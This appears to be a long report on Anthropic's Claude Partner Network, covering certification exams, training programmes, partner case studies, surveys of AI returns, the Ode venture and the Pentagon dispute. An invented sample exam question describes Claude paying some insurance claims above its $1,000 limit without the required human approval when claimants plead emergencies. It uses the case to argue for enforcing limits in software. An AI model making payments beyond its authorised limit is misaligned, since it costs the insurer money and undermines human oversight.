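The insurer, with 3,000 employees and one claims department, doesn't need a partner that operates in three regions. It might do better with a Select firm that has already built two claims systems than with a Global Premier firm that has 100 customers in other industries, but it can't find that Select firm by tier alone. In June Anthropic said it would add specialisations for particular industries and uses, which would let a small firm stand out without hiring 90 more people.

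## How does Anthropic train and certify partners' staff?

People count toward the tier requirements once they pass one of Anthropic's exams. According to Anthropic, more than 400,000 people had completed training on Anthropic Partner Academy, a free website for partners, by July 2026, but only about 36,000 consultants had passed an exam.

The two are easy to confuse because finishing a course can also earn a certificate. According to Udemy, an online course company, the free certificate shows only that someone completed a course, while the paid certification shows that they passed a supervised test. In September Anthropic also launched Claude Academy, an online learning platform with 27 courses, which had drawn about 8 million visitors by early October, Millward reported.

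### The first exam

The network's first certification, Claude Certified Architect, Foundations, is for people who design applications that run on Claude. Candidates have 120 minutes to answer 60 questions, some of which have more than one right answer. They may not use notes, documentation or an AI assistant. Pearson, an education and testing company, supervises them online or at a test centre and checks their identity.

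The exam costs $125, according to Anthropic's certification FAQ. Firms at Select or above pay half, and Global Premier firms paid nothing until 31 August. A retake costs the same as the first attempt. Candidates must wait 14 days after a first failure, 30 after a second and 90 after a third, and they can take the exam up to four times in 12 months.

To pass, a candidate needs 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000. Some versions of the exam may be slightly harder than others, so Anthropic adjusts the scores to make 720 represent the same standard on each. The score is therefore not simply the percentage of right answers, but Uniqus, which runs a study site for the exam, estimates that candidates need about 72% to pass, or roughly 43 of the 60 questions.

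Only people who work for a member of the network can register, and they must use a company email address that Anthropic recognises. Karo (2026), in *What Is the CCAR-F Exam, and Is It Worth It?*, describes studying for several weeks before discovering this. A freelancer could set up a company and apply to join, but new members must commit to getting at least ten people certified.

The rules were different in March. According to CyberSkill's *CCAF Practice*, a firm's staff could not take the exam until ten of them had completed a set of courses and Anthropic had confirmed this, a check that took about five working days. The first 5,000 partner employees could take the exam free, as Educative noted at the time, and others paid $99. Each candidate had only one attempt. Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, an early FAQ, advised candidates to score above 900 on a practice exam first.

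That FAQ also said that certification would not affect a firm's standing in the partner programme, but by June it did, because the new tiers depended partly on certified staff. On 30 June Anthropic moved the exam to Pearson, raised the price, extended each certification from six to 12 months and retired the practice exam. Candidates can now prepare with sample questions in the official exam guide and a growing number of outside courses, including a free one from freeCodeCamp.

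### What the questions cover

The training company CloudThat lists five subject areas and their weights in its *Claude Certified Architect Foundations Exam Guide*:

| Subject area | Weight | What candidates need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic architecture | 27% | How to run an agent step by step, and how to divide a job among several agents |
| Claude Code configuration | 20% | How to set up Claude Code for a team of programmers |
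| Prompt engineering | 20% | How to write clear instructions and get answers in a format that other software can read |
| Tool design and the Model Context Protocol | 18% | How to connect Claude to databases and other software |
| Context management | 15% | How to choose what information Claude has in front of it during a long task |

The questions come in groups of about 15, and each group is about one realistic project. Anthropic has published six such scenarios, and each candidate gets four of them at random. Hightower lists all six in *Anthropic's Claude Certified Architect Exam (CCA-F)*, including an agent that handles customer support, a group of agents that do research together, and a system that extracts data from documents. Some candidates believe there are as many as 13 scenarios, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

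One skill in the largest subject area is knowing when an agent has finished. Suppose Claude is handling a water damage claim for the insurer. It can't open the policy database itself, so it sends the integrator's program a request to look up the policy. The program returns the result, and Claude chooses the next step. This cycle may repeat a dozen times for one claim.

The program should check the stop reason, a label in each of Claude's replies that shows whether Claude is waiting for a tool or has finished. If the program instead searched the reply for the word "finished", the sentence "I have finished checking the policy" would end the job before Claude had looked at the plumber's invoice. Stopping after ten rounds could also end the job too early, because a complicated claim might need 12. Uniqus recommends such a limit only as a safeguard against an agent that never stops.

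Another skill is reporting errors in a way that Claude can act on. *Claude Certified Architect — Foundations Certification Exam Guide*, an independent study site, separates temporary failures, broken business rules and missing permissions. If the insurer's payment system is down for a minute, Claude should try again. If the policy doesn't cover the damage, trying again won't help. If Claude doesn't have permission to open the customer's file, an administrator has to decide whether to grant it. Claude can't tell these cases apart if the tool returns only "error" for all three.

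### A sample problem

The following question is invented, but it tests a skill that the exam covers.

The insurer allows Claude to pay claims of up to $1,000 and requires a person to approve anything larger. Claude's instructions state this limit. In a test on 400 larger claims, Claude pays six without approval, usually because the claimant has described an emergency. What should the architect do?

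- A. Move the limit to the top of the instructions and add examples of emergencies.
- B. Use a more capable Claude model.
- C. Have a second Claude agent review each payment.
- D. Make the payment software send any payment that would take a claim above $1,000 to a person.

The best answer is D. Six mistakes in 400 claims is a rate of 1.5%, so an insurer with 5,000 larger claims a year could expect 75 unauthorised payments. Options A and B might reduce the rate to 0.5%, but that would still leave 25 a year.

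Option C looks better. If each agent missed 1.5% of the cases and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about one claim in 4,400. But the mistakes are probably related, since a moving letter about a flooded nursery could persuade both agents.

Option D doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. The software compares two numbers before it sends any money, and an emergency doesn't change either of them. D's wording has to require the software to add up everything paid on the claim. If the software checked only the size of each payment, Claude could settle an $1,800 claim with two payments of $900.

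Uniqus' *The Six Exam Scenarios* works through a similar case, in which a support agent may not issue refunds above $500 on its own. According to Uniqus' study site, the principle is to enforce such limits in the system rather than rely on prompts, which only guide the agent.

Options A, B and C would all help a little, which is typical of the exam. A candidate who wrote about taking it for Udacity (2026) found that more than one approach usually worked, and that the hard part was choosing the one fit for production with little time.

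### The later certifications

In March, Anthropic promised further certifications for sellers, architects and developers. *Anthropic Just Launched Three New Claude Certifications* (Hightower, 2026) reports that the company announced three more at a partner event on 8 July.

| Certification | Who it is for | Introduced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect, Foundations | People who design and build agent systems | March 2026 | $125 |
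| Associate, Foundations | Anyone who uses Claude on a project, including consultants and project leads | July 2026 | $99 |
| Developer, Foundations | Engineers who build applications with Claude | July 2026 | $125 |
| Architect, Professional | Experienced architects who plan systems for large organisations | July 2026 | $175 |

None of these is specifically for sellers. The Associate exam comes closest, because it tests everyday use of Claude and doesn't require programming.

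According to Educative, the Professional exam for architects covers seven subject areas and tests whether candidates can justify a design when several look reasonable. Candidates don't have to pass the Foundations exam first. A fifth certification, the Professional level for developers, followed in late 2026. The *Claude Certified Developer* page on Credly, which issues the digital badges, lists skills such as diagnosing failures in a running system, controlling its costs and protecting agents that can use tools.

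All of these count towards a firm's standing, and Anthropic's FAQ doesn't distinguish between them on this point. If they do count equally, a firm could meet the staffing requirement for Select by paying $990 for ten people to take the Associate exam. It would still need two customers with Claude in production, which would be hard to get without engineers.

### How many people have passed?

The totals have grown quickly, but reports have mixed up counts of certified people, certificates (one person can hold several) and organisations. The June to August figures below come from *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (Millward, 2026), and the October figures come from Millward's report on the new academy. The 30 September figures come from the S-1, as quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026).

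| Date in 2026 | Certified people | Certificates | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 10,000 | Not given | Not given |
| July | 36,000 | Not given | 1,300 |
| Late August | About 75,000 | About 85,000 | Nearly 2,000 |
| 30 September | Over 150,000 | Not given | Over 4,000 |
| 2 October | Not given | Over 175,000 | "46,000 companies" |

There were about 1.13 certificates per person in August and about 1.17 a month later. Both ratios are plausible now that people can take several exams.

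The last two company counts can't both describe firms with certified staff, because the number would have to have risen from 4,000 to 46,000 in two days. The 46,000 figure probably counts all companies in the network, since about 42,000 had registered by late August and another 4,000 could well have joined in the following month. No source confirms this, but the S-1 is the safer source either way, because a company can be sued over false statements in it. If the network had 46,000 members, about 9% of them had certified staff by October, up from less than 5% in August.

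The number of certified people doubled in September. Firms had a reason to hurry because Anthropic was going to review their tiers on 1 October. The cheaper and less technical Associate exam may also have helped. None of the totals is broken down by exam, so the S-1's figure of 150,000 certified people doesn't show how many can design a system for an insurer.

In July, Anthropic listed ten Global Premier partners with targets totalling 200,000 staff, including 50,000 at Accenture and 30,000 at PwC. The total is more than the number of people who had passed at all 4,000 organisations by the end of September. Deloitte's target was 15,000, the same as in its earlier announcements.

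Smaller firms have made commitments too. Ascendion plans to certify its entire engineering team of 8,000 before 2027. Caylent, a cloud consultancy in California, has gone from about 100 certifications early in the year to more than 1,300. Its chief executive, Val Henderson, told Haranas that she wanted the company to be Anthropic's leading systems integrator, and that Anthropic was introducing it to more customers. Demand also seems strong among individuals. Corfield told Millward that an event in Bengaluru meant to certify 5,000 people had a waiting list of 29,000.

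### What does a certificate show?

A certified architect has passed an exam, taken without help, that spends a couple of hours on questions about realistic projects. The certification is of some use to the insurer because someone who passed probably knows that a payment limit belongs in the software, and an integrator that gets this wrong could lose the insurer a lot of money.

It's hard to tell how selective the exams are because Anthropic has not published a pass rate. Corfield said in *Anthropic's Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers* (Millward, 2026) that Anthropic was making them hard and "tricky to pass". The rapid growth in certified staff doesn't show whether they are, since 150,000 people could have passed whether 170,000 or 500,000 tried.

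Repeated attempts also make a pass less informative, because a customer who sees a badge can't tell whether its owner passed on the first attempt or the fourth. A candidate with a 40% chance of passing each time would have an 87% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, even if they learned nothing in between. Retakes are normal in professional exams, though, and a person who fails on a bad day deserves another try. Hightower also reports that the supervision software sometimes signed candidates out mid-exam while the clock kept running.

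A more serious problem is that Claude changes faster than the exam material. Karo compared the July exam guide with Anthropic's documentation and found several differences. Some were minor, such as a new name for the tool that starts a subordinate agent. Another, which could cause real harm, concerned skills, which are sets of instructions that Claude loads for a particular kind of task. According to the guide, a setting called "allowed-tools" limits which tools a skill can use, but according to the documentation, it only approves those tools in advance, and blocking a tool requires a different setting.

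An architect who had learned the official study guide's version might list two harmless tools and believe that Claude could no longer use the payment tool, when nothing had blocked it. Karo did not sit the exam, so its questions may be more accurate than the guide.

Anthropic deals with such changes through yearly renewal. Certified people review what is new and take a short, free, unsupervised test online. This makes it easy to stay certified, but Anthropic checks people's identity only the first time, even though it gives that check as a reason to trust the credential. The first renewals are due in March 2027.

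The exam also doesn't test many of the skills the insurer is paying for, such as finding out how experienced claims handlers make decisions, working with a 30-year-old database, or persuading a sceptical manager to trust the new system. Geoffroy Pajot, who runs AI partnerships at Capgemini, said his clients want people who know firsthand how to solve real problems, and don't talk about certification counts or training volume.

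### Basecamp and the Frontier Academy

Anthropic has two programmes that go beyond courses and exams. One is Basecamp, an immersive course based on the material Anthropic uses to train its own applied AI staff. About 4,000 people had completed it by early October, fewer than three for every 100 certified people.

The newer programme is much more expensive. On 2 October 2026, Anthropic launched the Claude Frontier Academy and committed $100 million to it, separate from the $100 million it had promised the partner network in March. Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) set a goal of training 10,000 "frontier deployed engineers" by the end of 2027. The industry usually calls them forward-deployed engineers, meaning engineers who work inside a customer's organisation and build systems there. Anthropic had been considering such a programme since at least the spring, when its first exam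 FAQ mentioned a future "Black Belt" certification for these engineers.

The first participants come from the consultancies Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey, and from three large customers: Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the investment bank Morgan Stanley and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Training customers' staff matters because a bank with its own trained engineers may need fewer consultants. Corfield said the skills shortage was a problem for the whole market, and that an organisation's own staff already know its systems, data and constraints.

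The academy's first programme is a 12-week residency, loosely modelled on the training of doctors. Employers nominate experienced software engineers, and Anthropic considers their engineering knowledge, communication skills and whether they have helped other people adopt AI. Nominees don't need to have built an agent, but each must have a specific Claude project to lead at work.

The residency starts with three days in person with Anthropic engineers and licensed instructors, in San Francisco, New York or London. Residents practise on simulated projects for large organisations. On the fourth day they work alone on a new scenario and receive a grade. They then return to their employers and lead their own projects, with support from Anthropic engineers.

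Suppose the insurer sends one of its engineers and assigns her the water damage project. Over the 12 weeks, she would have to connect Claude to real policies, get the design through a security review and deal with whatever went wrong. If she then passed a final assessment, she would earn a Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer badge. An employer could learn much more from that badge than from a multiple-choice exam result, although a lot would depend on how strictly Anthropic graded the work. Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027.

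$100 million divided equally comes to $10,000 per engineer. Millward's report on the residency mentions no tuition fee, but employers still pay their engineers' salaries. For an engineer who earns $200,000 a year, 12 weeks' pay is about $46,000. The employer wastes little of that, because she spends most of the time on a project it wanted anyway.

Anthropic should also benefit, because every resident's project uses Claude. A project that brought Anthropic $1,000 a month would match the $10,000 in ten months, before the cost of running the model.

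The goal of 10,000 engineers looks ambitious. Only five full residencies can run one after another between October 2026 and the end of 2027, so each would need an average of 2,000 engineers, or many residencies would have to overlap. The first ones will probably be smaller, because the programme is still in early access. Anthropic hasn't made clear whether an engineer counts towards the goal after the four days of training or only after earning the badge.

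## What do partners deliver, and does it work?

Partners report large time savings on particular tasks, such as moving an old database or checking news articles for signs of financial crime. It is much harder to tell whether their customers end up better off overall. Nearly all the figures come from the partner or the customer, and many compare the time a project took with an estimate of how long it would have taken without Claude.

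### Moving Arborgold's database

Arborgold sells business software to small and midsize gardening and landscaping companies. Its owner, Teamfront, hired Caylent to move the software from a SQL Server database to an Amazon one to avoid rising licence fees. The old database contained 2,500 stored procedures, which are small programs that run inside a database to do tasks such as adding up an invoice. Engineers would have to check each one and often rewrite it before it would run on the new system.

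Caylent used Accelerate, a system it had built for such projects. Anthropic's *Caylent turns months of migration work into days with Claude Agent SDK* describes how the current version works. One Claude agent lists the procedures, and the system grades them by difficulty and removes unused ones. Claude translates the rest, another agent checks each translation before the system accepts it, and a third writes a summary with time and cost estimates. Ordinary scripts handle steps that need exact results, and engineers check unusual cases. Arborgold was an early customer, so its project may have run on an older version.

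Accelerate found that 1,850 of the 2,500 procedures were unused. It translated 436 of the remaining 650 in about three hours, and Caylent's engineers did the other 214 by hand. Caylent compared the time this took with two alternatives:

| Method | Hours for 650 procedures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by hand | 2,600 | Estimate of four hours each |
| Other AI tools | More than 650 | Estimate |
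| Accelerate and engineers | About 223 | Caylent's record of the project |

Anthropic's headline figure, a 90% cut in engineering hours, comes from comparing the first row with the last. But Caylent's engineers needed only about an hour for each of the 214 hardest procedures, not four. At that pace, doing all 650 by hand would have taken about 670 hours, so Accelerate would have saved two-thirds of the work, which is still a good result. The engineers may have been faster because Accelerate had already analysed the code for them, in which case the real saving was higher.

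Caylent also projected that the new database would cost about 77% less to run. Teamfront now wants to do the same at other companies it owns, which may be the best sign that the project went well.

### Screening for financial crime at LSEG

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) runs World-Check, a database that banks use to check whether a customer has links to crime, terrorism or political office. More than 200 analysts keep it up to date from thousands of sources in over 60 languages. The consultancy Indicium AI and Amazon's cloud division helped LSEG build a platform that does much of the first reading of those sources.

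ZenML's *AI-Powered Content Curation for Financial Crime Detection* (2025) summarises a conference talk about the platform by Chris Hughes, a director of engineering at LSEG. The software picks out the people, companies and ships in an article and looks for them in existing World-Check records. It filters out irrelevant articles, such as one about a donation to a local church. An analyst then sees the important facts and decides what to publish. LSEG chooses between Claude and Amazon's own models for different steps, so the platform's results can't all be credited to Claude.

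Hughes recommended building such a system gradually. The simplest version only summarises an article for an analyst, which can save time even if the model is sometimes wrong. Later versions compare articles about the same person or let several agents share the work. When analysts reject the software's suggestions more often than usual, the engineers know to look for a problem.

Barrett (2026), who runs AI projects at Indicium, reports in *Accelerating Insights with AI Content Curation at LSEG Risk Intelligence* that the platform reduced review time by 65% and freed 33% of researchers' time. The two figures are consistent if reviewing articles used to take about half of a researcher's day. Hughes said only that updates which used to take hours now take minutes.

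When Indicium AI (2026) announced in June that it had become a Preferred partner, it stated the result slightly differently, saying that researchers' productivity had risen by 33%. That isn't equivalent to the earlier claim, because researchers who can do the same work in two-thirds of the time can do about 50% more of it. Indicium also described the platform as "agentic fraud detection", although in January Barrett had presented AI agents as a plan for the coming year.

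Neither Barrett nor Hughes published an error rate, which matters more here than it did for Arborgold. A bank may open an account for a money launderer if the software discards an article about that person, or turn away an innocent customer if it confuses two people with the same name. Keeping analysts in charge reduces the risk of rejecting innocent customers more than the risk of accepting launderers, because analysts can't review an article that the software never shows them.

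The project also predates the Claude Partner Network, so the $100 million can't have paid for it. LSEG is also a reference customer for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which has published its own account of how LSEG speeds up product releases.

### Training programmers at Pictet

Pictet, a Swiss private bank that manages about 800 billion Swiss francs, asked for training instead of a finished system. In early 2026 it decided to give Claude Code to its 1,500-person technology division and brought in the consultancy Artefact to teach them. Artefact developed a half-day workshop and ran it 25 times for groups of about 20. The workshop covered how an agent works, how to connect Claude to other tools, and how to use it on real code.

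More than 500 people attended, and about 700 now have access to Claude Code or Claude Cowork, a related product for people who don't program. The bank requires Claude to process business data in the EU, or in some cases only in Switzerland, and doesn't allow anyone to train models on it. The bank started with programmers because their work had the loosest rules on where data could go.

The clearest result in Anthropic's *Pictet turns weeks of work into hours with Claude Code* comes from the compliance department. Pictet wanted to compare more than 50 of its internal directives with current regulations. It had estimated that the work would take three people two weeks, but with Claude Code it took hours.

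Nobody did the same work by hand, so it's unclear how long that would have taken or whether people would have found gaps that Claude missed. The story also doesn't include the number of workshop attendees who still use what they learned. Zachary Schillaci of Artefact argued that companies often see the value of AI only through this kind of training. That is plausible, but Pictet didn't compare programmers who attended with those who didn't.

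### Results without a customer's name

Readers cannot check many of the most impressive claims because the customers are anonymous. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) reports that an insurance underwriting process was shortened from ten weeks to ten days, and that a COBOL project was on time and under budget even though it had four times as much code as expected. It also names a customer, the American hospital group Advocate Health, but gives no results for it.

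The Korean technology company LG CNS rebuilt a 20-year-old project management system for an unnamed construction company. Anthropic's *LG CNS modernizes 20-year-old enterprise systems with Claude* reports that the work took seven months and cost about half as much as a conventional rebuild would have. The team converted 2,888 of the system's 2,913 APIs, but the new system was still in final testing, so users had not yet found out how well it worked.

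DXC Technology, which runs software for insurers, used Claude to build a tool that works out what an injured employee earned before an accident, which determines the weekly compensation. According to Anthropic's *DXC brings Claude to the insurance backbone running billions of policies*, DXC had a working version in eight hours, and it was "80% right on the first pass".

That is fast for a calculation that often delays projects by months, but the other 20% could leave many people with the wrong amount. DXC sent that part to claims experts, so an insurer considering a similar tool should ask how long both the first version and the corrections took.

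### How partners organise around Claude

Caylent opened a dedicated unit, Anthropic Consulting and Engineering, in April 2026. Its teams work inside customers' organisations and build software with Claude Code. They can also use DevBench, a system Caylent first built to get through its own engineering backlog. Caylent has about 1,300 certifications but only a little over 900 employees, so some people must hold more than one. It would have to hire before it could reach the 1,000 certified people that Global Premier requires.

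Caylent's chief executive, Val Henderson, didn't tell Haranas how many customers Anthropic had introduced to Caylent or whether they had signed contracts. Accelerate also helps with sales, because Caylent can run it on a prospective customer's systems before signing a contract and estimate the time and savings within hours, which used to take weeks. These estimates are useful, but Caylent has an interest in making the savings look large.

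Trace3, a technology services company in California, helps clients control what they spend on AI. Vendors charge for models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. An agent that rereads a long file at every step can use many tokens. Kevin Rogers, who leads Trace3's data practice, told Millward that clients want to budget their tokens more intelligently. Some also hope to pay for Claude by giving up other software.

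Sending simple work to a cheaper model can save money. Suppose the insurer pays 50 cents to process a claim with a large Claude model and five cents with a small one. If the small model can handle 80% of the claims, the average cost falls to 14 cents. DXC and Caylent both divide work between models this way. The insurer has to test the small model carefully first, because one wrongly paid claim could cost more than the small model saves on thousands of others.

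Trace3 also combines Claude with products from startups. Its chief technology officer, Tony Olzak, told CRN that moving from a prototype to production raises "a million problems" and that customers shouldn't try to build every solution themselves. Neither he nor Rogers gave figures for what Trace3's clients had saved.

PwC, which also works with OpenAI, places its own engineers with clients. Patrick Pugh, who leads its alliances, wants PwC's people to work so closely with its technology partner's that clients can't quite tell who works for whom. This could keep clients from being passed between the two companies when something breaks, but it could also make it harder to know which company is responsible for a mistake, unless the contract assigns responsibility.

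PwC has set up a separate business group that uses Claude to reorganise clients' finance departments. It first tried Claude on its own accounts, for jobs such as journal entries and explanations of differences between planned and actual spending.

### What surveys say about returns

A Bain survey from June 2026 suggests that many companies' AI projects have been disappointing. *New Survey Says AI Is Falling Woefully Short on One Big Promise* (Small, 2026) describes the sample as 951 large companies in nine sectors. According to Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, 37% had aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20%, but almost 40% of those that measured the results had saved 10% or less.

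Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* applied the 40% figure to all the companies in the survey, but the figure covers only those that measured their savings. Bain also asked about automation in general, including older software that follows fixed rules, so the savings don't all come from models like Claude. A company that used AI to sell more without cutting costs would look like a failure by this measure.

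A saving below 10% can still be worthwhile. If the insurer's claims department costs $20 million a year, an 8% saving is $1.6 million, which would cover the integrator's $1.5 million fee from the earlier example in about a year, not counting the cost of Claude. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* also reports that 43% of companies saved more than 10%, and 14% saved more than 21%.

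Bain's explanation is that many companies expected AI to need less supervision than it does. Only 7% had fully autonomous agents in production, while 38% required a person to approve the agent's work. If the insurer had planned for Claude to settle most claims alone, but a person still had to check every one, it would save much less than expected. The most common obstacle was getting access to the company's own data, which 41% mentioned. Connecting Claude to old databases is a large part of integrators' work, so this finding supports hiring one.

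Bain isn't neutral, because it sells advice on fixing these problems. In August it also became a Global Premier partner, and Anthropic announced that Bain had helped unnamed clients with old code raise productivity by 30% to 50%. Still, as a future partner of Anthropic, Bain had little reason to understate the returns on AI.

Another consultancy, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reports in *Why AI Pilots Rarely Deliver Value* that just 6% of companies see meaningful value from AI in the form of lower costs and higher revenue. Yet in a separate BCG survey of 152 chief executives, nearly nine in ten saw benefits "in targeted areas". Both figures can be true if most companies have a few useful projects but not enough to change the results of the whole business. Partners' success stories are usually about the useful projects.

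Company accounts offer a check on what executives tell consultants. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies with different levels of AI use. Companies in the early stages of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than those that didn't use AI, while those that had built it deeply into their work were about 6% more profitable. This would be expected if companies pay for integration and training first and benefit later. But profitable companies can also afford more ambitious AI projects, so the higher profits may have come first. The study found no significant link between AI use and revenue per employee.

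*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review, lists a study of European and American companies from 2019 to 2024 which found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly at large firms. The data predate the agents that partners now install, so the effect may differ today.

### Does outside help make a difference?

None of these surveys shows whether companies do better with a partner than without one. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at MIT, comes closest. It found that AI projects with external partners succeeded twice as often as those that companies built alone. According to BigDATAwire, 67% of the projects with partners reached deployment, compared with 33% of the others.

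The evidence behind this is thin. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. For specialised tools, they counted a project as successful if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting benefit. External partners could include software vendors as well as consultancies.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the same report, 20% of organisations had tested a specialised AI tool and 5% had put one into successful use, a success rate of 25%. But if projects with partners succeeded 67% of the time and the rest 33%, the overall rate would have to be between 33% and 67%. The figures must be based on different definitions or different groups of projects.

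Even a reliable gap of this size wouldn't prove that partners caused it. A company that can spend $1.5 million on an integrator probably also has a larger budget and more support from its managers. But companies may hire partners for their hardest projects, which would make partners look worse than they are.

A field experiment avoids this problem, though it didn't involve consultants. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers took 515 fast-growing startups and showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. So knowing what has worked elsewhere can help, and a partner with many customers has plenty of that knowledge. But a startup can reorganise in ways that a bank can't, and finding a use for AI is much easier than getting it through a security review.

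### Why success stories can't settle the question

Asked about returns, Corfield told CRN in August that partners have good references from their own use of Claude and from their customers' projects. He said they can explain the return on investment and total cost of simpler work with some confidence while they prepare for more complicated agents. He also said customers now care more about business results and their choice of models than about the price per token.

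Corfield didn't give figures for partners' projects as a whole. Some customers seem to worry about cost. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude, and Trace3 has found enough demand to build a practice around the problem.

The references Corfield mentioned are also a biased sample, because partners choose which projects to publish and need public stories to reach a higher tier. Codurance, a software consultancy, said it was building up its customer stories and would report its progress toward the next tier. This isn't dishonest, but it gives firms a reason to write about projects that went well but not the others.

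Suppose a partner has finished 15 projects, enough for the Preferred tier. Three cut the customer's costs by 30%, six made no difference and six raised costs by 10%. On average, the projects saved 2%. The partner needs only three public stories, and if it chooses its three best projects, each story will truthfully report a 30% saving.

Anthropic could learn much more by asking its partners for the results of every project, including those that customers abandoned, and it could publish the totals. The insurer could also run its own test by giving Claude to a randomly chosen half of its claims teams six months before the rest. It could then compare the two groups' mistakes, settlement times and costs, including the integrator's fee and the bill for Claude.

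## What conflicts and risks does the programme create?

Anthropic and its partners both earn more when organisations use Claude, but their interests sometimes differ, and their customers' interests may differ from both. Anthropic has helped set up a consultancy that can compete with its partners. Partners advise customers on which model to buy, while Anthropic rewards those partners for Claude projects. Accenture has also agreed to evaluate the safety of the models it installs. The US government restricted Claude twice in 2026, which left some organisations without a model they had planned to use.

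### A consultancy of Anthropic's own

On 4 May 2026, less than two months after launching the network, Anthropic announced a company that would do much the same work as its partners. The company's co-founders were the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists five more backers: General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo Global Management, Sequoia Capital and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC. CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* puts the financial commitment at $1.5 billion. Anthropic's announcement didn't give the size of Anthropic's stake.

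In July the company took the name "Ode with Anthropic". Hellman & Friedman (2026) described it as a standalone company built on Fractional AI, a consultancy acquired in May. Fractional AI's co-founders now run Ode, and Anthropic's engineers work alongside Ode's.

Ode is for mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. Anthropic thinks they could gain from AI but lack the people to build and run advanced systems. At a group of medical practices, for example, Ode's engineers might start by asking doctors which paperwork takes up most of their day, then build tools that fit the software the practices already use.

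The insurer with 3,000 employees could hire Ode for the claims project, so its integrator might have to compete with Ode for the work. Ode would have Anthropic's engineers on its team. It can also find customers through its investors, whose network includes hundreds of companies, according to Business Wire's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs*. If one of those investors owned the insurer, that investor could introduce Ode to the insurer's managers and profit from both companies.

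Anthropic responds that there is enough work for everyone. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model" and that systems integrators were still central to reaching large enterprises. That is plausible while customers want more projects than consultants can deliver. If demand slowed, Ode would be taking customers from other firms.

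Rao's answer is also more reassuring for Accenture than for a small consultancy, whose customers are more likely to be mid-sized. In March Corfield had said that partners would handle all of Anthropic's business with small and midsize customers. That could still be true, because Anthropic said Ode would join the Claude Partner Network too. But a regional integrator that heard Corfield's promise probably didn't expect one of those partners to be a company Anthropic had founded. Anthropic also didn't say in its announcement whether deal protection would stop Ode from pursuing a customer that another partner had already found.

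Ode has since bought a member of the network, Casper Studios, which had reached Select in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic's enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* reports that Ode did not disclose the price. The two firms had already worked together for Sphera, a software company, with Ode building an internal tool and Casper automating parts of customer support, consulting and project planning.

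A possible buyer backed by $1.5 billion may be good news for the founders of a small partner. The change is less clearly good for Casper's customers, because their consultants now work for a company tied to the vendor whose model they install.

Apollo, one of Ode's backers, also manages the funds that bought Trace3 last year. If a company in Apollo's portfolio needs help with Claude, Apollo can send it to either firm, so Trace3 can't be sure of being the first choice.

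Partners would find a similar arrangement at other vendors. CRN notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Amazon have invested in teams of engineers who work inside customers' organisations, and that they too say these teams complement partners.

### Partners that also sell other software

Many consultancies earn money by installing and maintaining business software from companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce. Early in 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapt Claude Cowork to particular industries, and shares in subscription software companies fell. Millward recalls that cybersecurity shares also fell after Anthropic introduced a tool that looks for weaknesses in code. Investors seem to have feared that customers would use Claude instead of buying separate programs.

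When CRN asked Corfield about this in March, he said AI would amplify great existing software. He pointed to Anthropic's closer relationships with Salesforce and Microsoft, and to how many people on his team had worked for such companies. He wanted to bring the two kinds of company together rather than have them "at loggerheads".

Anthropic's later products make that harder. In November it released a test version of Claude Sheets, which may compete with Microsoft Excel and Google Sheets. A consultancy might be paid to replace a customer's old program with Claude, but lose the yearly fee it earned for maintaining that program.

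### The Pentagon's designation

The network launched during a dispute that affected any partner with military customers. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

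Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that on 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to stop its contractors, and the companies they work with, from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made a company such as Leidos choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In early March, the Pentagon took the narrower formal step of designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which by Dario Amodei's account only stopped customers from using Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

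Anthropic sued in two courts, because the designation rested on two laws and only one court can hear challenges under the second. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association for technology companies, explains how the cases ended up with opposite results:

| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in Northern California | 27 August: unlawful |
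| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 25 September: upheld, by two votes to one |

This is why some reports describe Anthropic as winning and others as losing. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

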